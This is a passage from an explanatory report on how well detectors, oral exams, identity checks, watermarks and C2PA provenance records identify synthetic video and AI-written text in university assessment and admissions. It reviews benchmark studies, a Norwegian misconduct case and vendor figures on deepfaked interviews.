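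The detector that Hong and colleagues built was even weaker. It was 86% accurate on videos from Jieyue, a source absent from its training data, but less accurate on videos from Sora, Veo and Jimeng. Its accuracy was 36.6% on clips that Stable Video Diffusion had animated from a still image. The training set contained no videos made this way, though a student could easily make one with a photograph and a script. The training set also had only 1,312 synthetic clips, which may have further limited the detector's accuracy.

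Text detectors are similarly uneven on unseen generators, detecting the output of most new models but missing most of the output of a few. A generator's age or quality does not reliably predict the failures in either field. FORGE was 95% accurate on Veo 3, a recent and highly realistic generator, but 79% accurate on MuseV, which Mai and colleagues had left out of their collection because its videos were so incoherent. Ma and colleagues also found that better generators were not consistently harder to detect. Unlike text detection, video detection also depends on the type of input given to the generator. A detector may recognise videos made from a written description but miss those the same generator makes from a photograph.

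### When the real footage is unfamiliar too

EA-Swin, FORGE and the detectors in AIGVDBench were tested on synthetic clips from new generators, but the real clips came from the same collections as those in the training data. This gave them an advantage, because a detector could do well by recognising familiar real footage. A university would use a detector on recordings from students' bedrooms, which probably resemble neither the synthetic clips nor the real ones in these tests.

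*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (August 2026) removed this advantage. It took 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, floods and accidents, and gave nine generators the first frame and a written description of each. It then tested seven specialised detectors on the results. These detectors had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 in earlier published tests, but on the crisis clips their average was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator.

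At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips, the seven detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the synthetic ones. Flagging 5% of all clips at random would do about as well.

Comparing three detectors across the tests shows how much the test conditions matter:

| Detector | AIGVDBench, mostly commercial generators | Mai and colleagues, generators not in training | Crisis clips, commercial generators |
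|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NPR | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| DeMamba | 0.69 | 0.95 | not tested |

(All figures are average AUROCs.) Mai and colleagues had retrained all three detectors on ten generators and on real footage like that in their test, which probably explains why the detectors did so much better there. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator in the crisis test, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the detector usually rated the real clip as more likely to be synthetic. These detectors may give shaky, badly lit footage a higher score than a clean synthetic version of it, which could put an honest student with a cheap webcam at a disadvantage.

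The shared first frame also made the task harder for some detectors. The researchers used one generator, Wan 2.2, to make videos of the same scenes with different amounts of real material. They then tested five configurations of AI models that other teams had trained to detect synthetic video. These detected an average of 70.5% of clips made from a description alone, 42.7% of those that also started from a real frame, and 28.3% of those with a real frame at both ends. The seven specialised detectors showed no such steady decline, but on average they did no better than guessing in any of the three conditions.

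General chatbots were not much help either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, correctly classifying about half of the synthetic clips and roughly three-quarters of the real ones. GPT-5.5 correctly classified more than 99% of the real clips but fewer than 5% of the synthetic ones.

Software and human viewers also tended to miss the same videos. Five reviewers in a row had judged 633 of the synthetic clips to be real. Gemini caught 34% of these, compared with 50% of clips from the same mix of generators. A marker who is fooled by a video and then checks it with software therefore gets a less independent second opinion than it seems.

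### Compression, resizing and reposting

Compression makes video files small enough to share by discarding detail that viewers hardly notice. Much of that detail is fine texture, where some generators leave traces. Resizing merges neighbouring pixels, and lowering the frame rate removes some of the movement a detector would compare.

The crisis-event study simulated what happens when people repost a video. The researchers took 150 of the real clips and their synthetic counterparts, compressed them twice in different formats, halved their height and width, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a fake news logo. They applied the same changes to real and synthetic clips and tested the five configurations again:

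| Version of the clips | Average share of synthetic clips caught |
|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% |
| Recompressed | 29.9% |
| Recompressed, with a news logo | 14.0% |
| Recompressed and reduced in size | 7.9% |
| All changes together | 1.4% |

The changes mostly made the detectors more likely to label any clip real, but they didn't eliminate false positives, the errors that would harm honest students. After all the changes, the four configurations of the Skyra detector caught between 1.2% and 2.4% of synthetic clips and wrongly flagged between 2.7% and 16.0% of real ones. Each configuration was therefore more likely to flag a real clip than a synthetic one.

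Detectors with higher initial accuracy can handle altered clips better. Mai and colleagues found that EA-Swin missed 3.5% of unaltered synthetic clips, 5.8% after blurring, 6.2% after heavy compression and 15.9% after stronger compression combined with added noise. FORGE's average AUROC on five sets of clips fell only from 0.90 with light compression to 0.88 with heavier compression. These tests made fewer changes at once than the simulated reposting did, so they don't show that either detector would remain accurate under those conditions.

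A university can avoid some of the damage by asking students to upload the original file instead of a link to a video site. This won't help with a recorded video call, because the calling software has already compressed the picture. A student who wants to evade detection can also shrink and recompress a video before submitting it, and blame the poor quality on an old laptop.

### Shortcuts in the training data

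A video detector can learn to distinguish file formats instead of real and synthetic video if the two kinds of clips in its training data have different formats, just as a text detector can learn length or genre instead of authorship. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Ma and colleagues converted all their videos to the same compression format to prevent this shortcut, but other shortcuts are harder to anticipate.

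The crisis-event study found by accident that the detector Skyra relied partly on timestamps. Skyra receives a set of frames together with the time at which each occurs. One version of it caught 96.4% of Wan 2.2's clips when they all lasted about five seconds, but only 33.8% when the same generator made clips of varying lengths from the same scenes. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the gap in detection between clips ending at exactly 5.00 seconds and other clips shrank from 48.6 percentage points to 1.5. Skyra had learned to use the times because, in its training data, an ending at exactly five seconds was associated with whether a clip was real or synthetic.

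Visible logos are another possible shortcut. Some companies' generators stamp one on every video, and a detector trained on such videos may learn to recognise the logo. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested this with 3,000 real videos and 3,500 synthetic ones from five generators. Wang, Liu and Sun trained ten detectors on real videos without logos and synthetic videos with their logos intact. For testing, they erased the logos from 700 synthetic videos and added fake logos to 600 real ones.

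All ten detectors caught fewer synthetic videos once the logos were removed, and their detection rates fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Eight of the ten also wrongly flagged significantly more real videos when those videos had a fake logo. The most accurate detector, DuB3D-FF, caught 78.4% of the synthetic videos with their logos and 69.3% without them. Its false positive rate rose from 13.6% to 22.2% when the real videos had fake logos.

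Erasing a logo means painting over part of the picture, which could have confused the detectors. To check, Wang and colleagues left the logo alone and painted over an area of the same size elsewhere. Detection fell by no more than 2 points in the six detectors they tested this way, so most of the drop after erasing the logo came from its absence. In four detectors they examined more closely, removing the logo lowered detection by 11 to 14 points for Sora 2, whose logo is the most prominent, and by about 3 to 6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2.

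Most detectors still caught the majority of videos without the logos, so they had learned to use other signs as well. Adding altered videos to the training data recovered 3 to 4 points in the two strongest detectors. But a high score on Sora 2 clips is hard to interpret unless the testers removed the logo first, because a student can crop or erase it. The experiment covers only visible marks, not watermarks hidden in the pixels.

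A mark on the screen can shift a detector's result in either direction. A generator's logo made the detectors in *RobustSora* more likely to flag a video as synthetic, while the news logo in the crisis-event study made other detectors less likely to do so. Students often add a university crest or use an editing app that stamps its name in a corner, and these experiments don't show how such marks would affect the score.

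Zhou and colleagues looked for a subtler shortcut, in which a detector learns to recognise individual generators rather than anything they have in common. They trained a very simple classifier to identify each clip's generator from the internal numbers that a trained detector computes for the clip. With only five examples from each of ten generators, the classifier was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The detector's internal numbers evidently contained a lot of information about which generator made each clip, and that information is of little use for detecting clips from a new generator.

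Simply disrupting this information made matters worse, because some of it also helps to separate real from synthetic. FORGE therefore gives each small part of a clip a priority for disruption:

priority = importance for naming the generator − α × importance for telling real from synthetic

During training, FORGE alters the 10% of parts with the highest priority and teaches the detector to reach the right answer anyway. After this training, the simple classifier could identify the generator only 43.4% of the time, and the detector detected about 10 percentage points more clips from generators outside its training data. The value of α sets how strongly the method protects useful evidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed this protection by setting α to zero, average accuracy was 89.0%, about the same as without the method and nearly five points below the full version.

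### False positives on students' recordings

The figure a university most needs is how often a detector wrongly flags an ordinary student speaking to a webcam. None of these six studies reports it, and none tests a product sold as a video detector. They do report, or allow one to calculate, error rates on other real footage:

| Study | Real footage | Detector | Real clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
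| Mai and colleagues | Mostly general web video, some video games | EA-Swin | about 1.5% |
| Hong and colleagues | Stock footage and a research collection | Their full system | about 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | YouTube, TikTok and other collections | Ten detectors | 14% to 40% |
| Crisis-event study | News and public footage of crises | Five configurations | 6% to 51% |

Even the lowest of these false positive rates would be a problem where synthetic video is rare. Suppose 20 of 2,000 student presentations are synthetic. If EA-Swin performed as it did on generators it had not trained on, it would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 30 of the 1,980 genuine ones, so only about two in five flags would be right. A detector with a false positive rate of 9% would wrongly flag about 178.

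The false-positive rate could be higher for webcam recordings. Calling software can blur the background and smooth the skin, and the video can freeze when the connection drops. Background blur creates an artificial edge around the head, and smoothing removes fine texture, so a detector might flag either as a sign of synthetic video in an honest recording.

In AIGVDBench, each detector examined eight frames from little more than the first second of a clip. Checking a ten-minute presentation the same way would mean examining hundreds of separate stretches. If each of 500 stretches had a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, an honest student's recording would get about five false flags on average. So a university needs to know the false positive rate for a whole recording, which depends on how the software combines the results from each stretch.

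A university could measure a detector's false positive rate itself by asking volunteers to record presentations under supervision, using their own laptops and the usual calling software, with background blur both on and off. By the 3/n rule, 300 such recordings without a single flag would suggest a false positive rate below about 1%. As with text detectors, the university would need to repeat the test for each new version of the detector, and also whenever the calling software changed.

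## Synthetic video in university assessment and admissions

Hardly anyone has measured how often students submit synthetic video. *Deepfakes and Higher Education* (Roe, Perkins and Furze, 2024) reviewed 182 peer-reviewed papers on deepfakes from several disciplines and found none set in higher education. The papers mostly dealt with detection methods, malicious uses and possible benefits elsewhere, so the researchers had to infer the risks to universities from other settings.

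*Deep-Fake it ‘til you make it* (Perkins, 2024) describes a proposed research agenda covering the ethics of deepfakes in teaching, university policies, ways to keep trust and manage a crisis, and possible changes to publishing and peer review. Perkins also invited academics to complete a survey of their attitudes, but this can't show how many students use deepfakes to cheat.

Little research has appeared since. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), a review of AI-generated tutors and similar uses in online courses, produced no original dataset. The most direct evidence comes from one misconduct case in Norway and one company's figures on admissions interviews.

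### Three videos in a Spanish course

The University of South-Eastern Norway runs a one-year Spanish programme, taught partly online and partly through meetings. Students must submit videos of themselves speaking Spanish on a set topic. In autumn 2023, one student submitted three videos, two for compulsory coursework and one for part of an exam. The Norwegian newspaper Khrono obtained details of the case (*Student tried to fool examiner with fake video*, 2024).

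The student's pronunciation was perfect much of the time, but she made elementary mistakes and consistently gave some words an English accent. She mispronounced Buenos Aires and the name of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. Her lips didn't match the words, and the picture looked blurry and artificial. All three videos had similar oddities.

Her lecturers had never met her, because she had not come to the meetings. They invited her to an interview to check whether she spoke Spanish as well as the videos suggested, but she did not reply. The university's digital education unit, which had no experience of such cases, also looked at the videos and thought they could indicate cheating.

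The university's disciplinary board concluded that the videos were fake. It relied on the examiner's statement, which described a mechanical voice, mismatched lips, a face that looked manipulated, mispronounced familiar words, and a general level typical of AI-generated text. The board cancelled the coursework and the exam and excluded the student for both semesters of 2024. The case papers record that she had admitted using AI to prepare her answers, but not how she used it. She sent the board no written statement and withdrew from the programme.

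The uneven pronunciation is probably the strongest evidence that the video is fake. Someone who speaks Spanish that well would be unlikely to mispronounce Buenos Aires, whereas speech software might read a name by the rules of another language. The level of the text is much weaker evidence, because a student could be reading an AI-written script aloud. Her admission is also ambiguous, since it may refer only to the script.

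Khrono reports no detector score. As far as its account shows, the board based its decision on what people had seen and heard. The parts of the board's reasoning that Khrono quotes don't mention the unanswered invitation. The university refused to share the videos, so nobody outside it can check the examiner's description.

The case also provides little evidence about how detectable better fakes would be. Hans Jacob Ohldieck, who is in charge of the subject, said this fake was not sophisticated enough to escape detection, but he expected later ones to be. He wanted more supervised exams and live oral exams, but was reluctant to give up the videos because they had made it easy to give students feedback on their pronunciation.

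### Deepfakes in admissions interviews

British universities often interview international applicants by video to judge whether they are genuine students. Enroly, a company that conducts such "credibility interviews", has published figures for about 20,000 of them from the January 2025 intake. According to The PIE News' *Deepfaking emerges as “growing reality” in student interviews* (2025), 1.3% involved outright deception, which is about 260 interviews:

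| Type of deception | Share of interviews | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Lip-syncing | 0.6% | 120 |
| Deepfake attempts | 0.15% | 30 |
| Third-party support | 0.1% | 20 |
| Not broken down | 0.45% | 90 |

Some of the last group were presumably people posing as the applicant, since Enroly also mentions impersonation. More than seven in eight of the deceptive interviews did not involve a deepfake, so software that detects only generated faces would miss most of the deception Enroly found.

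The vendor, Enroly, detected and reported these cases itself, and told its partners that it was staying ahead of the threat. The published figures don't show how it identified deepfakes or whether anyone confirmed them. The true number could be higher if Enroly missed some, or lower if it mistook poor connections for fakes. BUILA's *Deepfaking emerges as “small but growing” trend in student interviews* adds that Enroly had flagged no deepfakes in the September intake. The increase from none to about 30 could mean more attempts, better detection, or both.

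When deepfakes are this rare, even an accurate detector would be wrong about most of the interviews it flags. If 30 of 20,000 interviews were deepfakes, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine interviews would produce about 28 right flags and 200 wrong ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14%, less than a tenth of the lowest rate in the benchmark tests. The result also depends heavily on how many deepfakes Enroly missed. If there were 300, the same detector would produce about 285 right flags and 197 wrong ones.

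A wrong flag could seriously harm an applicant. The Home Office told The PIE News that people who use deception may face a ten-year ban on applying for British visas. The detector could still be useful if a flag led only to another interview, because staff would repeat about 230 interviews instead of 20,000.

### From essays to recordings and live calls

Doubts about essays have made recorded and oral work more attractive. Perkins notes that lecturers have been encouraged to let students show what they know in formats other than writing, and that video once seemed more personal and secure. But even a genuine recording can be poor evidence of what a student knows. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 workshop for computing lecturers. One participant had asked 700 students for a written explanation of a programming project and a short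 demonstration video. Most of the videos seemed genuine, but AI had written many of the scripts.

Pre-recording also lets students regenerate a fake video until they are satisfied. Inga Strümke, an AI researcher, made this point to Khrono and called it a bit naive to ask for a video on an online course. Some admissions interviews now have the same weakness. *How to prepare for the rise of the robot university interview* (Burnett, 2026) describes interviews that are not live and are assessed by AI.

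A live conversation does not allow unlimited attempts. Times Higher Education's *Interactive orals offer a solution to AI over-reliance in higher education* (2025) recommends unscripted conversations built around a realistic scenario, such as advising a fictional company on an ethical problem. The examiner changes the scenario as the student responds, so prepared answers soon no longer fit.

Universities often hold these conversations by video call, where software can change the speaker's face while they talk. In *It Looks Like You, It Sounds Like You, It Moves Like You* (Rawsthorne, 2026), Mollie Dollinger, who directs assessment reform at Curtin University, warns that students can now make an avatar with their own likeness, voice and mannerisms, and that online oral interviews are no longer foolproof. The article doesn't describe a student who has done this.

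Honest students may suffer too, since Perkins expects some people to doubt an outstanding presentation merely because deepfakes exist. To settle such doubts, a university needs one kind of check to find out whether the person answering understands the work, and another to find out whether that person is the enrolled student.

### What live questioning can establish

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes students at New York University who submitted thoughtful project reports but often couldn't explain a single decision in them. A spoken exam conducted by AI became the final for 73 students in two successive classes. The software asked about each student's project and then about a case from the course, and based its follow-up questions on the answers.

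In surveys afterwards, 70% of respondents from the first class and 66% from the second agreed that the exam had tested their actual understanding. However, nobody has compared the grades with blind marking by human experts.

At Akbar and colleagues' workshop, one lecturer said that students who had done their own programming answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes on the first question. But the lecturer may have decided who had done the work partly from these same conversations, so the account doesn't give an error rate.

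Students can also understand work they didn't write. Another lecturer recalled a student whose code plainly came from an AI model, but who understood it and had an answer to every question. That student deserved credit if the course allowed AI, but otherwise had broken a rule, and the oral exam would not have revealed it. Oral exams can also cast doubt on honest students, because some failed to answer hypothetical questions about projects they had done themselves. The participants recommended asking students to change or extend their work on the spot, which is harder to rehearse than an explanation.

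#### Cost

Examiners' time is the main expense. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two people examining 36 students for 25 minutes each would cost about $750 at $25 an hour, or about $21 per student. For 1,000 students and slightly longer exams, they put the cost at roughly $25,000, compared with $3,400 for their AI system. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the exam.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports two recurring limits in research on oral exams in computing: examiners' hours grow with enrolment, and consistent marking depends on scripted questions. One lecturer at the workshop had shared the work among 10 to 15 teaching assistants, who first sat in on reviews together to align their standards. Another examined only some students each week without announcing which, so everyone had to be ready. According to participants, teaching assistants are not allowed to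 grade in the UK, so the first approach would not work there.

Having AI question students about their essays saves time, but students may also use AI to answer. Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built a prototype that asks such questions by text. They recommend using it in a supervised room because a student could otherwise paste in answers from another AI model.

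A spoken exam taken at home is harder to cheat in, but cheating is still possible. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that if a fluent student repeated an AI system's answers heard through an earpiece, neither the transcript nor the video would show it. Students in their second class also opened the exam with a personal link, which they could have passed to someone else. They had to record themselves by webcam, and that recording would have been the main evidence of who was speaking.

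#### Who may do worse

Oral exams favour people who can speak quickly under pressure. One international student in New York knew the material but had trouble putting it into English during the exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos warn that students who stutter or process information slowly may also get lower marks than they would in writing. The first version of their software made this worse by asking "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence.

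In the first class, 83% of respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one. The share fell to 63% in the second, after improvements such as asking fewer questions at once. Some students with anxiety-related disability accommodations, however, found the AI examiner less stressful than usual exams. Practice may also help, as *Scalable Conversational Assessment* mentions a large programme of oral exams in which stress fell after the students' first one.

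### Checking who is on the call

Some identity checks ask the person on camera to do something unexpected, such as turning their head, while software looks for flaws in the picture. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, using 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two face-swapping programs in the other 72.

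When the volunteers sat still, the detector had an AUROC of 0.878. This rose to 0.988 when averaged over a random series of gestures, even though the detector hadn't been trained on those two programs. Turning or leaning the head seemed to help, changing expression made no clear difference, and covering part of the face made one of the programs harder to detect. A university can't assume a check that worked last year still works against current software.

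Response times were also some evidence of a face swap. People typically took 3.1 seconds to complete a gesture as themselves, and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds with a swapped face. But part of that delay came from the software and its connection, and a student's slow laptop might cause the same delay.

The complete system missed 2 of the 72 face swaps and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). At those rates, it would catch about 29 of the 30 deepfakes in Enroly's 20,000 interviews and reject roughly 2,200 genuine applicants. With so few genuine sessions, the true rejection rate could be from about 3% to 26%. The published rate also excludes sessions in which someone ran out of time, and the six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group.

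A successful check shows only that the face on screen is probably live and unaltered. Staff still need to compare the face with a photograph of the enrolled student, and the check can't reveal an earpiece or a helper behind the camera. The check could also exclude people who can't turn their heads or move quickly, so a university would have to offer them another way to prove who they are.

Continuous monitoring during an exam can catch some of that outside help, but it has drawbacks. For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American students with disability accommodations. The students feared that the software or a supervisor would misread their behaviour, and controlling that behaviour distracted them from the exam. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but the fear has some basis. The paper cites research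 in which monitoring systems were more likely to flag students with darker skin, and reports of systems flagging students who fidgeted or looked away.

Monitoring may not save staff time either. Lecturers at the July workshop said that replacing live supervisors with recordings that AI flags for human review had increased the reviewing work. They also said privacy law prevents such recording in some places.

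### Meeting students in person

A face swap cannot work in a face-to-face meeting, and a supervisor in the room can check an identity card and look for hidden devices. Cath Ellis and Mollie Dollinger argue in Future Campus' *The Real Cost of Convenience* that a trustworthy degree now needs at least some supervision of this kind. Not every assessment needs to be supervised this way, and the examiner can be elsewhere if a trusted person sits with the student at a partner institution or regional study centre. A university could then keep its remote oral exams while removing most opportunities for synthetic video.

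The obvious objection is that many people study online because they can't easily travel. Australia has about 330,000 online students, according to Rawsthorne. Dollinger's *We credential them, but we've never met them* lists those who depend most on online courses: people in rural areas, people with disabilities or caring responsibilities, and mature and part-time students. Ryan Morony, a single father of three with a full-time job, told Rawsthorne that attending in person "wouldn't have worked at all".

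Ellis and Dollinger reply that it is also unfair to let everyone's degree lose value. That is a reasonable defence of verification in general, but it doesn't help the student who can't reach a centre. The burden depends on how often students must attend. One supervised exam a year near home would be far less of a burden for someone like Morony than weekly classes.

Dollinger and twelve co-authors have since proposed three ways to verify learning in online degrees. Two use in-person supervision, at approved locations or in accredited workplaces. The third stays online and relies on regular live contact between a student and the same educators over a long period. An impostor would have to keep up the deception for months, and educators would notice if a different person appeared halfway through. But if an impostor attends from the first meeting, the educators will come to know that person as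 the student, so long-term contact works best after a reliable initial identity check.

It also requires stable staffing. Future Campus' *Online Degrees and the QA Question Nobody Wants to Answer* cites a figure of 60% of Australian academic staff on casual or fixed-term contracts, and these staff may leave before their students graduate. All three models need money for people and coordination, but universities often treat online teaching as the cheaper option. Workshop participants said that time zones made live oral exams impractical on some international distance courses with only 50 to 70 students.

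Optional meetings offer little protection. In the Norwegian case, the Spanish programme already brought students and lecturers together, but the student who submitted the three videos could stay away. One compulsory meeting at the start of the year would have given her lecturers a real face and voice to compare with the recordings.

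## Watermarks and signed records for text and video

The detectors tested so far search for traces that generators leave by accident, and those traces can change whenever a company releases a new model. Companies can also have their generators add a mark to text or video during generation, which a matching checker can find later. Until recently, these marks were of little use to universities because ChatGPT's text didn't carry them. European law began to require marks in August 2026, and the largest AI companies have started adding them to text as well as to pictures and sound.

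### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) described a version that later research often builds on. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary, say half, on a "green list". The list looks random and changes at every step, so the same word can be green in one sentence and not in the next.

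The program then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If green tokens had 50% of the probability before, they now have 88%. But if a single non-green token had 99% of the probability, the green tokens' share rises only from 1% to about 7%. The watermark therefore has much more effect when several tokens are plausible than when one is nearly certain.

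Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the language model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, gives the test:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G is the number of green tokens in the text. Ordinary text should contain about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

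With a γ of 0.5, an ordinary 200-token passage would contain about 100 green tokens. If a passage of that length contains 130, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary passages would have a count that high by chance.

If a student keeps the first half and replaces the second with their own writing, the first half still has about 65 green tokens, and the second has about 50 by chance. G is then about 115 and z is about 2.1. Roughly one ordinary passage in 50 would score that high. A university that checked 50,000 human-written passages would expect about 1,000 false alarms with a threshold of 2.1, compared with fewer than one at 4.2.

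The calculation doesn't depend on the writer's style. An honest student doesn't know the key, so plain English should produce no more green tokens than ornate English. Ordinary detectors lack this protection, as the second-language essays showed. The limit on detecting unmarked text also doesn't apply to watermarked text. The calculation treats tokens as independent, but a repeated phrase produces the same green tokens each time, so a careful checker must count it only once. An essay that quotes a chatbot at length may also contain the mark legitimately.

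### Short passages, diluted essays and synonyms

For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the passage's length. A 50-token passage in which 65% of the tokens are green has a z of only about 2.1, the same as the half-replaced passage. A stronger bias can compensate, but it can also make the text worse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 with as few as 35 tokens by using a δ of 2 and beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one.

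A watermarked paragraph can go undetected in a long essay. If a student pastes the 200-token passage into an essay of 2,000 tokens, the whole essay has about 1,030 green tokens and a z-score of only 1.3. The checker can examine ten separate stretches instead, but if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a human-written essay has nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

Scattered edits weaken a watermark more than replacing one block does, because the preceding tokens determine each green list. If the list depends on the previous two tokens, a token contributes to the watermark only when it and those two are unchanged. Changing 10% of the tokens at random therefore leaves about 73% of the signal (0.9³), and changing 25% leaves about 42%.

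*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* also tested paraphrasing by other AI models. Much of the signal survived, with an AUROC above 0.85 at 200 tokens. But an AUROC of 0.85 is of limited use to a misconduct panel. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would mean catching only about a fifth of the paraphrased passages at a false positive rate of 1%.

### The text watermarks now in use

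Google's SynthID-Text uses secret scores to choose between candidate words, rather than favouring a fixed list. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The model picks the higher-scoring word, or picks at random if they tie. Suppose the model has two equally likely words to choose from. Half the time, both draws produce the same word, which has a 50% chance of scoring 1. When the draws differ, the chosen word has a 75% chance. Overall, 62.5% of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50% in ordinary text. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still appears half the time.

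To test whether users would notice a text watermark, Google compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million Gemini chatbot responses, some watermarked and some not, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) adds that the difference in ratings was not statistically significant, and that people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that a company can watermark text without annoying its customers, but the ratings don't measure how often a lecturer would find the watermark in an edited essay.

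Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the company's current models and several older ones, some of which may not mark text reliably if the user changes the settings that control randomness. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates, which a teacher would need to know how much weight to give a watermark.

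OpenAI took longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) describes a watermark that the company had built but not released. OpenAI said then that evading it was "trivial", for example by having another model rewrite the text, and worried about the effect on non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. On 5 October 2026 it announced a new watermark, textGrain, which limits how much watermarking can restrict the model's choice of words.

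Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports results for passages on psychology. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese news report, adds results for edited text. The target false positive rate was 1%:

| Passage | Watermark found |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unchanged | 92% |
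| Editing test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Editing test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

Detection was also substantially lower in mathematics, where often only one next symbol is correct. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it warns that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are watermarked 400-token ChatGPT texts. If the students leave them unchanged, the checker finds about 92 and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900, so 91% of its flags are correct. If the students replace a quarter of the words, it finds 17 and still wrongly flags 9, so only about 65% are correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more of the edited essays.

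### What a mark shows about permitted help

A watermark shows that a particular company's AI was involved in the wording, which is more specific than an ordinary detector's score. For example, if a student declares that they used no AI except Grammarly, and Claude's watermark appears throughout the essay, the panel has something definite to ask about. But universities often also need to know how much help the student had and what kind.

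The watermark can only attach to words the model chose. Anthropic explains that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark even if the student wrote the original unaided, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

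A low z also has several possible explanations. The value of 2.1 could come from a passage that is half AI-generated, a much shorter one that is entirely AI-generated, or a fully AI-generated text on a subject that left the model few choices. The checker can measure the length but not how freely the model could choose, so it can't reliably convert z into a percentage. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark is a clue to a text's origin but can't show how much of it came from AI and how much from a person.

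One way around this is to compare essays with each other. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) proposes judging AI use from watermarks with conformal methods, which set a threshold from past examples instead of a formula. A lecturer might collect 99 essays that students wrote with only the permitted help, and flag a new essay only if its watermark score is higher than all of them. If the new student worked under the same conditions, the chance of a false flag is 1 in 100. That guarantee is an average across the class, so students who translate their drafts, for example, could have much higher scores and be wrongly flagged more often. For this reason, the paper treats small subgroups as a separate problem.

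Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, objects that a label showing only that someone used AI groups legitimate help for non-native speakers and some disabled people with deception. A university can avoid part of this problem by asking what the student used AI for before treating the label as suspicious.

### Watermarks in the picture

A video watermark uses tiny changes to the picture that viewers don't notice. Video has more room for a watermark than text does, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose a generator makes each of 10,000 small areas of a video very slightly lighter or darker, following a secret pattern. In ordinary footage, about half the areas would match the pattern by chance. If 52% match, z is (5,200 − 5,000)/√2,500, or 4. A 200-token text would need about 64% green tokens to reach the same value.

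If compression then destroys half of the signal, the match falls to 51% and z to 2. Checking 40,000 areas at that match rate brings z back to 4. This example treats the areas as independent, although neighbouring parts of a picture are not. A ten-minute video presentation has many areas to check, but students can't be expected to write essays four times as long to make a watermark easier to detect.

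Google's SynthID uses an encoder to hide a watermark in images, video, audio or text, and a matching decoder to recover it. In *Explaining SynthID*, Rijo (2026) says the watermark in a file is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. This is a design goal rather than a measured survival rate, so it would be useful to test the watermark with the simulated reposting that severely reduced the performance of the video detectors in the crisis-event study.

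Google DeepMind extended its SynthID watermark to video in 2024 but said it "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content (Google DeepMind, 2024). The SynthID decoder looks for marks from tools that use SynthID. OpenAI has applied SynthID to its images since May 2026, and its public checkers cover images and audio. The United Nations University notes that Claude doesn't generate video or audio, so Anthropic's marks have little bearing on a fake presentation.

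Unlike the visible logos in *RobustSora*, a hidden signal is usually hard to remove without changing much of the picture, and a student without access to a checker can't easily tell whether the removal worked.

### Signed records attached to a file

A provenance record stores information about a file's origin alongside the picture instead of inside it. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can all write these records, also called Content Credentials.

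When a generator finishes a file, it records which software made the file and computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents. It then signs the record with a private key that only the generator's company holds. A checker uses the company's public key to confirm the signature and computes the hash again to see whether the contents have changed. If a student trims a video in a program that supports C2PA, the program can add its own signed entry describing the edit.

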